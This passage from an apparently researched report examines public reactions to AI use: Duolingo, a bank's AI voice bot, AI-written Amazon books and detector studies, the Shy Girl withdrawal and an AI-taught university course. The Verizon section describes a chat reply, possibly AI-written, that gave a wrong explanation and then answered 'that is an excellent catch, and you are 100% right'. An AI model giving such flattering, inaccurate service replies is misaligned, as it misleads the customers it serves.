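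The same number of new users is also a smaller percentage increase for a bigger app. Duolingo's growth rate was lower in the year to the third quarter of 2026 than in the year before, but it added more daily users, about 14.4 million compared with about 13.4 million.

Duolingo's recovery in 2026 should be interpreted with the same caution. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* says that management credited faster growth in the second quarter to a better product, marketing and a one-time "Streak Revival" campaign. But that growth was measured against a quarter in which the backlash had held down user numbers. With 49.4 million daily users in that earlier quarter, growth a year later would have been about 19% instead of 23%. Growth then reached 29% in the third quarter, based on the figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026) reports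 that revenue, bookings and profitability all beat the company's expectations.

Revenue growth fell much further than user growth, and Duolingo gave a different reason for it. In November 2025 management said it was putting user growth ahead of short-term sales, and StockStory (2025) reports that the company had limited its experiments with ways to make money from users. Duolingo denied that cancellations were to blame. The subscriber figures partly support this, because they show growth rather than a large net loss. In the second quarter of 2026 Duolingo had 12.7 million paid subscribers, 17% more than a year before, while total bookings, the value of what customers bought, rose by only 8%.

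Still, a net figure can hide departures. Someone with an annual plan who cancelled in May 2025 could have remained a subscriber into 2026, and by then a new customer might have replaced them. Measuring protest cancellations would require data on when each subscriber turned off renewal, ideally compared with the same data from countries where few people heard about the memo.

The backlash made Duolingo more careful about its posts and explanations, but it doesn't seem to have changed the company's use of AI in lessons, which continued as the memo had planned. On the November call, management said AI was speeding up lesson production and personalising teaching, at falling cost.

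### A bank's job cuts and a suspicious chat

Staff provided much stronger evidence against Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. Workers said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting that it hadn't properly considered all relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

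The bank had made a specific claim that could be checked against call records. Customers supplied part of the evidence by calling, but each knew only how long they had waited, while staff could see the whole queue. The union wanted to save the jobs, which gave an overseer reason to doubt its account, but it could also press the bank for an answer before a tribunal. The bank dropped the job cuts but kept using AI.

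Other reports of firms reversing course are much vaguer. The Washington Times (2026) reported that customers' complaints had led companies to "quietly rehire" workers they had replaced with AI, but gave no numbers for the companies it named and acknowledged that no reliable national count exists. It also cited a survey by the workforce firm Careerminds, in which about a third of companies that had made AI layoffs had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they had cut. These companies could have rehired because of complaints, but also because staff were overloaded or managers had expected too much of the software.

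A June 2026 complaint about the American phone company Verizon involved no announcement. *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI* (Sohail, 2026) describes a Reddit post by a customer who had used live chat to ask about bad reception at home. She was told the cause was an old address on her account. When she pointed out that a visiting service worker's equipment hadn't worked on her block either, the reply was "that is an excellent catch, and you are 100% right", which she thought sounded like ChatGPT.

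Sohail's headline says that Verizon is replacing its service staff with AI and enraging customers, but the only evidence is this one thread, and the article includes no response from the company. The customer called the other party a "rep". She may have been talking to a bot, or to a person sending AI-written suggestions, as some Taobao workers did. Verizon had already given its human representatives an assistant built on Google's Gemini models. Her complaint establishes that the first explanation was wrong, because the reply conceded the error, but Verizon would have to open its chat records to show who or what wrote that explanation.

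## Undisclosed AI books on Amazon: reviews, ratings and sales

Anyone can publish an ebook on Amazon at almost no cost, and authors who use AI don't have to tell their readers. Without an announcement like the one that set off the backlash against Duolingo, readers react mainly to the books themselves. Their reactions appear in sales, star ratings and written reviews, which at first seem to contradict each other.

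### Novels with AI text sell less, but people do buy them

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 novels in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. Nearly all were self-published, and none disclosed whether AI had written any of the text. The researchers sampled at random within each genre, without looking at the books' contents. They left out books that almost nobody buys, meaning those that had never ranked among Amazon's 1.5 million best sellers. The sales figures came from one of the "Big Five" American publishers, which tracks about 500,000 titles daily. These titles make up roughly 95% or more of the ebooks sold each day.

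The researchers obtained the full text of every novel and ran each chapter through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that divides a chapter into passages and labels each one. A novel's score is the percentage of its passages that Pangram did not label as human-written. The researchers called a score above 25% "substantial AI text".

One novel in five passed that threshold. These novels made up 12.1% of copies sold and 11.3% of revenue in the launch window, from any advance orders to 90 days after release. Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried other thresholds, and comparing the results shows how sales vary with the amount of AI text.

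| Share of the text that Pangram flagged | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Copies per title (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 1.14 |
| Up to 10% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 1.00 |
| 10% to 25% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 0.82 |
| 25% to 50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| More than 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 0.53 |

Novels that were mostly AI text sold less than half as many copies per title as novels with no AI text. Some of this gap may exist because AI novels are concentrated in the later years, when the average new novel earned less whether or not it contained AI text.

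Some AI novels still sold very well. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000. Novels with substantial AI text made up almost none of the sample's quarterly sales in early 2023 but about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The launch-window figure of 12.1% is lower because it includes the early period, when few novels contained AI text.

That 20% is a share of sales among novels released since January 2023. AI's share of all novel sales on Amazon would be lower, because readers also buy older books. The rise doesn't show that readers were growing to like AI novels more, since their share of sales can grow just because more of them are on sale. The researchers also couldn't tell whether not disclosing AI use helped these novels sell, because they had no disclosed AI novels to compare them with.

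### What critical reviewers say

Reviews can show whether buyers suspect AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) collected 1,577 reviews of 78 books from Amazon's bestseller lists in February and March 2026. The books came from eight categories, mostly non-fiction, including generative AI, computer security, American history and gardening. Of the reviews, 863 gave three stars or fewer.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored each of these critical reviews from 1 to 10 on five kinds of complaint, including the suspicion that AI had written the book. Dibia told the model not to give a high suspicion score just because a book was about AI, and counted a score of 5 or more as an accusation. A second model gave the same suspicion score to 99% of the reviews it rechecked. Dibia also scored 50 reviews without seeing the model's answers and disagreed with it about only one accusation. The counts are therefore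 a good record of what reviewers alleged, but Dibia did not try to establish which books AI had written.

Only 38 of the 863 critical reviews, or 4.4%, alleged AI authorship. The share was 35.1% in the Generative AI category, compared with 5.7% in gardening, 5.4% in computer security and less in the other five categories. But the Generative AI figure comes from 13 accusations against three self-published books, so it is weak evidence about the category as a whole.

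Even 4.4% probably overstates how often unhappy readers mention AI. Dibia sampled the reviews shoppers had voted most helpful and deliberately included many one-star reviews, which were more likely to contain accusations. The sample therefore shows the criticism a shopper is most likely to see, rather than what a typical reader thinks.

Two of the 38 reviews turned out not to mention AI. One, from 2018, suggested that the author hadn't written the book, which at that time would have meant a human ghostwriter. Two AI models sorted the other 36 by the main evidence each reviewer gave.

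| Main evidence for the accusation | Reviews |
|---|---|
| The style of the prose | 8 |
| None | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing, such as bad grammar | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd images | 4 |
| An author who doesn't seem to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| A style unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Only seven reviews relied mainly on evidence of how a book was made, citing visible AI output or a doubtful author. Most of the others described a bad book and inferred that AI had written it. The four reviewers who cited poor writing reasoned like the unsuccessful readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment, who wrongly expected AI to write less grammatically than people.

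The subject of a book also seems to affect whether reviewers allege that AI wrote it. Among reviews that strongly criticised a book as shallow, 13.0% also alleged AI authorship if the book was about AI, compared with 7.0% for other technical books and 4.4% for non-technical ones. Readers of books about AI may think of AI more readily, but people who write about AI may also be more likely to use it, in which case some of the extra suspicion is justified. Dibia's data can't separate these explanations.

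### Ambient and corroborated suspicion

Dibia distinguishes two patterns of accusation. In ambient suspicion, a lone reviewer uses "AI-generated" as a criticism of writing that seems generic or repetitive. In corroborated suspicion, several reviewers of the same book make the accusation independently and cite specific evidence.

Two reviews show that readers' general suspicion of AI can be wrong. In 2024 a reviewer complained that most of a book published in 2018 was "AI generated". In 2025 another wrote that a 2019 book "read like copied from ChatGPT". ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so neither author could have used it.

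Reviews of older books also give a rough idea of how common mistaken accusations are. Dibia's figures imply that 223 of the critical reviews were about books from before 2023, and that only those two, or 0.9%, alleged AI authorship. Of the other 640 reviews, which were about newer books, 34 (5.3%) did. Excluding the Generative AI category lowers the figure for newer books to 21 of 603, or 3.5%.

If readers wrongly accused new books as often as old ones, about 74% of the accusations against new books outside Generative AI would be correct. But the two accusations against older books are too few for a reliable estimate. The true rate for older books could plausibly be as high as about 3%, enough to account for nearly all the accusations against newer ones. Some reviews of older books will also date from before ChatGPT, when nobody would have thought to blame it, and later reviewers may have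 checked the publication date. Both would make mistaken accusations rarer for old books than for new ones.

Only eight of the 78 books received at least two accusations of AI use, and for four of those the reviewers also cited evidence of how the book was produced. One was a herbal guide whose alleged author, a reviewer said, "doesn't exist" and whose photos showed the wrong plants. Another was a colouring book in which a figure on a tree stump had leaves growing out of its head.

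Repeated accusations are harder to interpret when there is no evidence of how the book was produced. Four of the 18 critical reviews of a guide to a computer security exam alleged AI authorship, but none cited anything more specific than style or poor writing. Exam guides follow a published list of topics, so they can sound formulaic whoever writes them. The four reviewers may have correctly recognized AI writing, or they may all have made the same mistake.

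### Why accusations don't show up in stars or rankings

*The ChatGPT Millionaire*, a self-published guide to making money with ChatGPT, received the most accusations of AI authorship. Nine of the 18 critical reviews in Dibia's sample said AI had written it, yet it averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews and was second on its bestseller list.

Even if all nine accusers gave one star, changing their ratings to five stars would raise a simple average across the 4,603 reviewers by less than 0.01. More of these reviewers may have suspected AI, but the high average shows that most of them liked the book. People who buy a guide to ChatGPT may also not mind if ChatGPT wrote some of it. A shopper who looks only at the stars would see that most readers were satisfied but would not learn about the accusations.

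Accused books did not rank lower on the bestseller lists either. Their median position was 5.5, compared with 7.0 for books with no accusations in the sample, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the 20 books in the top three of their lists had at least one accusation.

This is weak evidence that accusations do no harm, because the sample contains only bestsellers. A book that lost most of its buyers after an accusation would have dropped off the list before Dibia looked. In March 2026, for example, the publisher Hachette withdrew the novel *Shy Girl* after readers accused it of being AI-written, and a withdrawn book can't appear on a bestseller list. Popular books also get more critical reviews, so they are more likely to be accused, which could hide a real loss of sales. To measure any loss, researchers would have to follow books before and after their first accusation,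 including those that fell off the list.

### How buyers can avoid AI books without recognising them

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, looked beyond bestsellers. They ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 ebooks sampled at random from all of Amazon's categories, and counted a book as an AI book if Pangram found any AI text in the preview. Amazon doesn't publish sales, so they used the number of ratings as a measure of how many people had read each book.

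AI books released from 2023 to 2025 had 61% fewer ratings than other books of the same category and month, after adjusting for time on sale. The AI books that had ratings scored 0.20 stars lower on average, and AI books also had worse sales ranks. The gap in readership narrowed over the three years.

These results are compatible with Dibia's because the two studies compared different groups of books. Reimers and Waldfogel compared books across the whole store by whether a detector found AI in them. Dibia looked only at titles that were already selling well, and compared those that readers had accused of using AI with the rest. Most AI books sell too little to reach a bestseller list, and the few that do may be good enough, or well enough marketed, to stay there despite some accusations.

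Chakrabarty and colleagues' sales figures fit this explanation too. Novels with substantial AI text made up 20% of titles but only 10% of the best-selling 5%. Buyers could produce this pattern without thinking about AI, by passing over a book after reading a dull preview or by choosing one with 4.5 stars over one with 4.2.

Much of the gap also comes from which authors use AI. In eight narrower categories, Reimers and Waldfogel could compare books by the same author. AI books released in 2025 had 78% fewer ratings than other books overall, but only 29% fewer than non-AI books by the same author. New authors and those who had been less successful before ChatGPT were more likely to use AI, and many of their books would have sold poorly anyway. The remaining 29% gap could also have causes other than readers disliking the AI text. For example, an author who produces books faster may promote each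 one less.

The studies disagree more about authors who don't use AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that in seven of eight genres, novels with no AI text earned less per title at launch in 2025 than in 2023. Their revenue per title rose by 35% in the other genre, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. They conclude that AI novels are diluting the market. Reimers and Waldfogel found that readership of human-written books stayed about the same, and that authors who had started before ChatGPT were publishing more than before. The results may differ because Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue in the first 90 days, while Reimers and Waldfogel used ratings over several years. Self-published novels may also have suffered more than books in general. Neither study was an experiment, so other changes in the market could explain the fall in revenue.

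A more dramatic comparison from Chakrabarty and colleagues is weaker evidence of dilution. The number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Their sample contains no novels from before 2023, so the number on sale would have multiplied as releases accumulated, even without AI. Novels also tend to sell best when they are new, so revenue would probably have grown more slowly than the number on sale.

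### Low sales may not discourage AI authors

Lower sales per book may not stop authors from using AI, because AI makes a book much quicker to produce. An author whose AI novels each sell half as many copies can reach the same total by publishing twice as many. Chakrabarty and colleagues identified 385 authors who kept publishing novels with substantial AI text after their first one, and 287 of them had increased their monthly output.

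Pen names weaken the check further. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite press reports of an author known as Coral Hart, who released more than 200 romance novels under 21 names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies in total, or fewer than 250 per novel on average. Disappointed readers can avoid a seller only if they recognise the seller the next time. A reader who avoids one of the 21 names may unknowingly buy a book published under another.

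Amazon's publishing limits have been generous to such authors. In September, Rogelberg's *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (2026) reported that Amazon allowed three new titles a day. By November, Amazon had capped new titles at two per format per week, according to Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026). That still allows about 100 ebooks a year.

### What an AI detector can miss

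The sales and ratings comparisons depend on Pangram correctly identifying AI text. In Pangram's own evaluation, the version that Chakrabarty and colleagues used wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. If a human-written novel has 200 passages and errors are independent, Pangram has about an 8% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Some novels in which it flagged only a little text may therefore contain no AI text. Random errors would almost never lead Pangram to flag more than 25% of a human-written novel, but it could repeatedly misjudge one author's unusual style.

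Ebooks from before ChatGPT are a more realistic test of false alarms. Reimers and Waldfogel checked 9,923 ebooks released from 2020 to 2022 and flagged AI in almost none of them.

Missed AI text is a bigger concern. Dibia cites an experiment with literary prose in which leading detectors flagged 97% of the text a model produced from ordinary prompts. After researchers trained the model further on one author's books, a process called fine-tuning, the detectors flagged only 3% of its text. This suggests that detectors can catch most text pasted into a book from a chatbot but miss nearly all text from a fine-tuned model.

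How much this matters depends on how many authors use fine-tuned models, which none of these studies measured. If one AI novel in five came from such a model, a detector with those detection rates would catch about 78% of all AI novels, and a detected share of 20% would mean a true share of about 26%. Dibia thinks commercial AI books may resemble fine-tuned text more than ordinary chatbot text. If so, the undercount would be much worse, but fine-tuning takes more effort than prompting a chatbot, and many authors may not bother.

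Release numbers offer a rough check on Pangram's finding of AI in 53% of new ebooks in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel count about 1.29 million new Amazon ebooks in 2022 and 3.08 million in 2025. If AI explained the whole increase, AI books would be 58% of the 2025 total. That is close enough to give Pangram's figure some support, although this estimate would miss authors who switched to AI but kept publishing at the same rate. Amazon disputes that monthly releases have tripled but would not share its own figures, according to FlowingData (2026).

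The share of AI books also varies greatly with the sample. Reimers and Waldfogel's 53% covers every category, including travel and computing, where AI is common, and it counts many books that hardly anyone buys. Chakrabarty and colleagues found at least some AI text in 37% of novels and substantial amounts in 20%. Rogelberg reports that Originality.AI flagged 63% of more than 2,000 recent books on religion. An accusation of AI use that would probably be right about one kind of book could therefore easily be wrong about another.

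### What authors have to tell Amazon

Amazon could know more than any detector company about which books contain AI-generated content, because it asks authors. Since 6 September 2023, anyone who publishes a new book through its self-publishing service, or edits and republishes an old one, has had to declare any AI-generated text, images or translations, according to The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*. Text that an AI tool wrote counts as AI-generated even if the author then edited it heavily. But authors do not have to declare "AI-assisted" content, such as their own writing that they have improved with an AI tool.

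Amazon doesn't show these declarations to shoppers. When the rule began, Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform* reported that the company had no current plans to identify AI books publicly. Reimers and Waldfogel confirm that buyers still couldn't see them in 2026. Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software, compared the current rule with 94 archived copies and found that its wording hadn't changed since September 2023.

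The novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied may therefore have complied with Amazon's rule even if readers weren't told about the use of AI. Some authors may have declared it to Amazon. Others may have used AI only to edit, which can affect how Pangram labels a passage, and the researchers counted every passage that Pangram did not label as human-written.

Publishing the declarations would help readers only if authors told the truth despite the disclosure penalty, and Amazon would struggle to prove that an author had lied. Authors have little to lose by being honest while the declarations stay private, so Amazon may get better information than it would if shoppers could see them. It could use that information to compare refunds and ratings for declared AI books with those for other books. Rogelberg quotes an Amazon spokesperson saying that the company takes "proactive and reactive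 measures" against books that violate its guidelines, but the statement doesn't mention checking the declarations.

### Counting only corroborated accusations

Some readers have started to label suspected AI books. Users of the book review site Goodreads keep public lists of "AI slop", and one list asks for books that people are "100% certain" AI wrote, though they could still be wrong. Reimers and Waldfogel note that the books on such lists mostly appeared as AI was spreading. But that doesn't show the lists are accurate, because even readers who were guessing would be unlikely to accuse older books.

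Dibia proposes a stricter rule for Amazon and other bookselling platforms, which would warn of possible AI authorship only when several reviewers had made the accusation independently and cited production evidence. In Dibia's sample, this rule would have flagged four books: *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, another self-published guide to making money with AI, and two gardening titles. It would have ignored the accusations against books that predate ChatGPT and the repeated but vague complaints about the exam guide.

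Requiring evidence matters because counting accusations alone would be unfair to popular books. Suppose 1% of critical reviews wrongly allege AI authorship, roughly the rate for older books in Dibia's sample. A human-written book with 20 critical reviews would then have about a 2% chance of at least two false accusations, but one with 200 would have a 60% chance. This calculation assumes that reviewers judge independently. In practice they can read each other's reviews, and a rival author or an online campaign could easily produce several matching accusations in a day.

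Production evidence can mislead too. Self-published authors often use pen names, so a reader may find no trace of a real author. An AI-made cover doesn't show that AI wrote the text. A guide to ChatGPT may quote the chatbot's answers as examples, so the evidence against *The ChatGPT Millionaire* is more ambiguous than the same evidence would be against a gardening book. Dibia didn't establish who wrote any of the four books, so the rule's precision is unknown.

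The rule would also miss most AI books. The AI books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample had an average of only six ratings, and many of those were presumably favourable or had no written comment. Such a book may never receive two critical reviews, let alone two that cite evidence. Fluent novels under plausible pen names could escape the rule even if they sold thousands of copies, because readers may find no obvious signs of AI use.

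Dibia's rule would therefore work better for choosing which books Amazon should inspect than for warning shoppers. Amazon could compare a corroborated accusation with the author's private declaration, then ask for drafts or proof of identity. Some human authors would be wrongly accused and have to answer questions, but they could do so before a public warning damaged their sales.

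## Shy Girl: a novel withdrawn after readers' accusations

Dibia's rule would probably not have flagged *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by the American writer Mia Ballard, because the readers who thought AI had written it could point only to its prose. Its publisher, Hachette, still withdrew it in March 2026, about a year after some readers began to suspect AI, though nobody has established how the book was written. It appears to be the first commercial novel that a major publisher has withdrawn because of evidence of AI use, according to the *New York Times* reporting summarised in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*.

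### From self-publication to withdrawal

In February 2025, Ballard self-published the novel, which is about an indebted woman who agrees to live as a rich man's pet. It did well on social media and collected more than 4,900 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.51 stars, according to Cavender in *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*. The New Statesman (2026) reports that an editor at Wildfire, a British imprint of Hachette, then bought it from Ballard without going through a literary agent. Two agents told the magazine that they were receiving more AI-written submissions. Wildfire published the book in November 2025 and sold 1,800 print copies in Britain. Another Hachette imprint, Orbit, planned an American edition for the spring.

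Published accounts give different dates for the first accusations on Reddit. The publishing consultant Thad McIlroy (2026), in *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year*, says they appeared five or six months before Hachette announced that it was publishing the book. The American announcement came on 30 July 2025, so that would be roughly February 2025. McIlroy also recalls being sent a link to a "year-old" Reddit thread in February 2026, which points to the same month. But Wall, in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, dates the accusations to mid-2025, when a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor listed signs of AI in the text. Cavender mentions only a post from January 2026, which drew more than 300 comments.

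The most likely explanation is that there were several threads, and that the January one was the largest but not the first. The self-described editor's post is harder to date. An article on Festivaltopia (2026), whose text is dated 28 January, mentions an editor's remarks on Reddit's horror forum, so the post could date from either mid-2025 or January 2026.

In January 2026 the accusations also reached YouTube, where a channel called frankie's shelf posted a video titled "i'm pretty sure this book is ai slop" that ran for two hours and 40 minutes. McIlroy dates the video to 19 January, while *Shy Girl is a window to the future*, published in Sutherland House's newsletter SHuSH, dates it to 29 January. The same month Max Spero, head of the AI-detection company Pangram, posted the result of a scan that classed 78% of the novel as AI-generated.

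McIlroy heard about the allegations in early February from an account executive at Pangram. He had the company scan the British edition, which scored 78.4%, and took the story to the *New York Times*. The newspaper spent about five weeks on it and approached Hachette on Wednesday 18 March. By Thursday afternoon the novel was gone from Amazon and Hachette's website, and Hachette said it would discontinue the British edition too.

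Hachette described its review of the text as thorough and lengthy. Somers (2026) reports in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* that Hachette also said Orbit had decided to cancel the book before the newspaper's article appeared. The newspaper may still have prompted the decision, because it asked its questions before publishing the article. But a lengthy review can hardly have begun on Wednesday and ended on Thursday. Either Hachette was already examining the novel when the newspaper called, or its review was shorter than it claimed.

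### Signs of AI and signs of weak prose

Readers and journalists cited many features of the text. Some are more common in AI writing than in human writing, while others are just faults they found with the book.

| Feature cited | How far it points to AI |
|---|---|
| Lack of depth, few convincing emotions | Hardly at all, since this is a common fault in fiction |
| Gaps in logic, metaphors that make no sense | Slightly, but hurried writers produce them too |
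| An adjective before almost every noun, constant similes | Slightly, but some writers of lyrical horror do this deliberately |
| Descriptions in lists of three | Slightly, because models overuse an old rhetorical habit |
| An inconsistent voice | Somewhat, because it suggests more than one hand, though not necessarily a machine's |
| Overused words, and contrasts of the form "this isn't x, it's y" | More strongly, if models favour the same words and comparable human novels use them less |

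The opening pages describe a pair of frilly socks as "a whisper of innocence over the bruises beneath". Cavender doubts that anyone thinks of their socks this way, but novelists often write things that nobody would think, and this narrator is turning into an animal. Publishers Weekly's review of *Shy Girl* opened by calling the book "lackluster", a judgment of quality that can be correct whoever wrote the book.

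Finding several of these features together is less conclusive than it seems. Suppose one novel in five is AI-written, about the share in which Chakrabarty and colleagues found substantial AI text, and four features are each three times as common in AI novels as in human ones. If the features occur independently, a novel with all four has a 95% chance of being AI-written. But if all four belong to a single ornate style, so that a writer who uses one uses them all, the chance is only 43%.

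A sample of Ballard's fiction from before ChatGPT would show whether this was simply her style. Her previous novel, *Sugar*, came out in late 2024, and Reddit users suspected AI in that too, according to acktar's *Who takes the fall when controversy strikes?*. A resemblance between the two books would therefore not show that the style is her own. According to acktar, no one found a leftover prompt in *Shy Girl*, as readers have in some other books, so there was no evidence from the book's production.

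### What the detectors could not settle

McIlroy checked Pangram's result with two other detectors, Originality and GPTZero, and both agreed. The *New York Times* also ran passages through several detection tools. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram was the only detector they tested that could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less and still detect AI text accurately. The agreement between the detectors makes it likely that AI produced a lot of the wording, although detectors that respond to the same habits of style can make the same mistake. McIlroy himself thinks such reports should serve "only for guidance, not as proof of guilt".

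Even a perfect detector could not show who used the AI, which is what Ballard disputes. She told the *New York Times* that she had not used it, and that an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version had done so without her knowledge. Her denial and the 78% score could both be correct, but only if the acquaintance rewrote most of the novel and Ballard published the result without checking it properly.

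She had given roughly the same account earlier, in a YouTube comment. Lincoln Michel's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* reports that she wrote that a friend who edited the book had "changed a lot of the wording" and that she had no time for a final check. Michel thinks she "seems to have basically confessed", but the comment concedes only that the book may contain AI text, not that she put it there. *A Major Book Release Was Scrapped Due to AI Accusations* reports that she said in the same comment that she could not guarantee an editor hadn't used AI. By March she was saying that the editor had used it.

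Some readers also thought that Ballard's answers in an interview about the novel sounded like ChatGPT. The interview would be more direct evidence of whether she uses AI herself, since the novel's editor presumably had no part in it. But this evidence is also only stylistic, and people do write sentences like "it's not just physical, it's psychological".

A draft from before the editing, or Ballard's messages with the editor, would test her account much better. She told the newspaper she couldn't explain how the book had been edited because she was pursuing legal action. Published accounts mention her plan for legal action but no court filing or ruling, and they don't include the editor's version.

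McIlroy compared the self-published text with the British edition and found copy edits and a new section. At least one person at Hachette had therefore gone through the manuscript line by line and either did not suspect AI use or did not act on the suspicion.

### How a complaint reached the publisher

The first readers to complain attributed what they noticed to AI, but their reviews sat among thousands of others, many favourable. The self-described editor turned a general suspicion into a list of features that other people could check. The video then spread the accusation much further. Michel counted 1.2 million views the day after the withdrawal, or about 670 for every print copy sold in Britain. Most viewers had probably never read the novel, so their agreement adds little to the evidence.

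Pangram contributed a number, which is easier to report than an impression of the prose. It also had a commercial interest, because it sells AI detection and a publishing scandal would help it find customers. Bawn described this problem with fire alarms, which come from groups with a stake in the decision. McIlroy had known Spero for a couple of years and has faith in his technical approach. Running two other companies' detectors was a sensible precaution, although those companies also sell detection.

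The *New York Times* added little new evidence about authorship, but it could embarrass Hachette in front of millions of people. Before a reporter called, the company could hope that the accusations would stay among online horror fans. After the call, exposure was almost certain, so Hachette lost the advantage that silence gives a firm that probably won't be caught.

Hachette probably would not have acted as soon if there had been only the readers' reviews. Accusations had been online for about five months when it announced the American edition. It went ahead with British publication in November, and neither the video nor Spero's scan led it to withdraw the book in January or February. McIlroy doubts that everyone at Hachette could have missed the accusations, since publishers buy self-published books largely because of the online discussion around them. If he is right, Hachette treated that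 discussion as a sign of demand and overlooked what some of the readers were saying.

The book industry researcher Rachel Noorda gives readers more credit. In Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), she says that Hachette became concerned after reviewers and readers began pushing back, and that limits on AI tend to reflect a publisher's market position more than an ethical principle. If the lengthy review did begin in January, readers may have prompted it and the newspaper may only have made it end sooner. Only Hachette's internal records could show whether that is what happened.

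Hachette may also have been worried about copyright. American law requires a human author, and Wall thinks doubt about whether the novel had one could have been a big part of the decision. But Wall notes that British law can protect computer-generated works, and Hachette dropped the British edition as well. Concern for its reputation with readers and authors would explain both decisions.

Because of the delay, Hachette sold the book for four months even though the first accusations had already been online for most of a year. But the final stage was extremely quick for Ballard. McIlroy decided not to contact her because he could reach her only through Hachette, which would have alerted the company to the story. Her denial reached the newspaper on Thursday evening, hours after the book had disappeared from sale.

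Ballard wrote that her mental health was "at an all time low" and that her name was ruined. *A Major Book Release Was Scrapped Due to AI Accusations* reports that she also received openly racist and sexist comments, many of them unrelated to AI. She had already lost some readers' trust by using a painting on the original cover without permission. That may have made the AI accusation easier to believe, though it wasn't evidence about who wrote the text.

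### An accusation that was wrong

A false accusation can do much of its damage before anyone has examined the evidence. In 2023 the University of California, Davis, failed William Quarterman, a final-year student, and referred him to its honour court because GPTZero had flagged his history exam as AI-written. In *More Human Than Human*, willfaitel recounts that Quarterman cleared his name by producing his document's Google Docs edit history, showing how the text developed. He also showed that GPTZero wrongly flagged the Book of Genesis and Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech.

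The speech and the scripture showed that the detector was unreliable, but an unreliable detector can still be right about a particular exam. The edit history was direct evidence of how Quarterman had worked, which is much stronger than an argument about adjectives. It still isn't perfect proof, since a patient cheat could retype a chatbot's answer by hand.

Quarterman was accused by a university using GPTZero, not by customers, and the software may have improved in the three years since. The honour court could also hear him and close the case, whereas nobody has the authority to clear a novelist in front of a million YouTube viewers. If Ballard's account is true, even an edit history might not satisfy her critics, because it would show large amounts of AI text being pasted into the manuscript and she would still have to prove who did it.

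In July 2024 the distributor Ingram pulled McIlroy's own book about AI in publishing after its automated filters identified the book as AI-generated. He said AI was used in about 1% of the text, in passages that demonstrated the tools. He complained on LinkedIn, an Ingram executive replied within hours, and the book was back on sale by the following Monday. A first-time author without industry contacts would probably have waited longer.

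Publishers may now check for AI before readers see a book. Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, cancelled a $2.4 million contract for an unpublished novel by Jerry Valade after detection tools raised suspicions, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026). Minotaur could not verify that the manuscript was authentic, and it was worried about copyright. The summary does not say that anyone proved Valade had used AI.

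A check before publication spares an author the public accusations that Ballard faced, but a human writer can still lose a contract if the detector is wrong. Such checks may also make authors less honest. McIlroy expects writers who admit to using AI even for a single sentence will now lose their contracts, and advises them not to disclose it. Publishers would then know less about how their books were written and would depend more on detectors and suspicious readers.

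## Paying for expertise: a Staffordshire University course and a Deloitte report

Readers of *Shy Girl* could judge for themselves whether they liked it. Someone learning to code, or a government department commissioning an expert review, is buying a credence good, because they are paying for knowledge they don't have. In 2025 the press covered a university course and a consultant's report in which careless mistakes had revealed the use of AI.

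### What the students noticed

In November 2025 the Guardian reported complaints about a coding course at the University of Staffordshire in England, whose 41 students were on a government-funded apprenticeship. According to Gizchina's *Some UK universities are using "AI teachers" to deliver lessons* (2025), two of them, James and Owen, hoped to move into cybersecurity or software engineering and noticed problems almost immediately. Their lecturer played slides while an AI copy of his voice read out the text. The writing switched between American and British English, and some slides referred to American laws for no apparent reason. Wilkins's *College Students Furious When Their Course Is Taught by AI* adds that students complained of suspicious file names and "generic, surface level information". In a video from the following year's material, the narrator's accent suddenly became Spanish.

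Some of these signs are weak evidence of AI use. A lecturer in a hurry might borrow American slides, which would explain the spelling and the laws, and plenty of human teaching is shallow. But an accent that changes mid-video is hard to explain without AI. One lecturer also admitted using ChatGPT to put together a tutorial at the last minute, and two AI detectors the Guardian tried rated parts of the material as likely AI-generated. The university defended its use of AI rather than denying it, so the students were right about the cause.

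### A direct complaint and a small concession

James raised his concerns early in the course. He later told the lecturer in class that everyone knew AI had made the slides, and asked him not to use them. A student representative said students had already complained, and that the university had replied that teachers could use different tools. The course leader eventually promised that human lecturers would teach the final class. The university told the Guardian that academic standards had not suffered and that AI supported teaching rather than replacing it. It had also posted a document that presented the material as part of a plan for academics to automate some of their tasks.

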